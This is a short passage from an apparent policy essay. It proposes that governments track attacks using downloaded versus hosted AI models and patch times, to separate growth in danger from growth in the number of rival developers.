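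Governments should measure danger separately from the number of rivals. They could track how many serious attacks used downloaded models, how many used hosted ones, and how long organisations took to install security patches. If attacks with downloaded models rose while the number of organisations able to train a successor model stayed the same, wider access would be adding danger without adding rivals.
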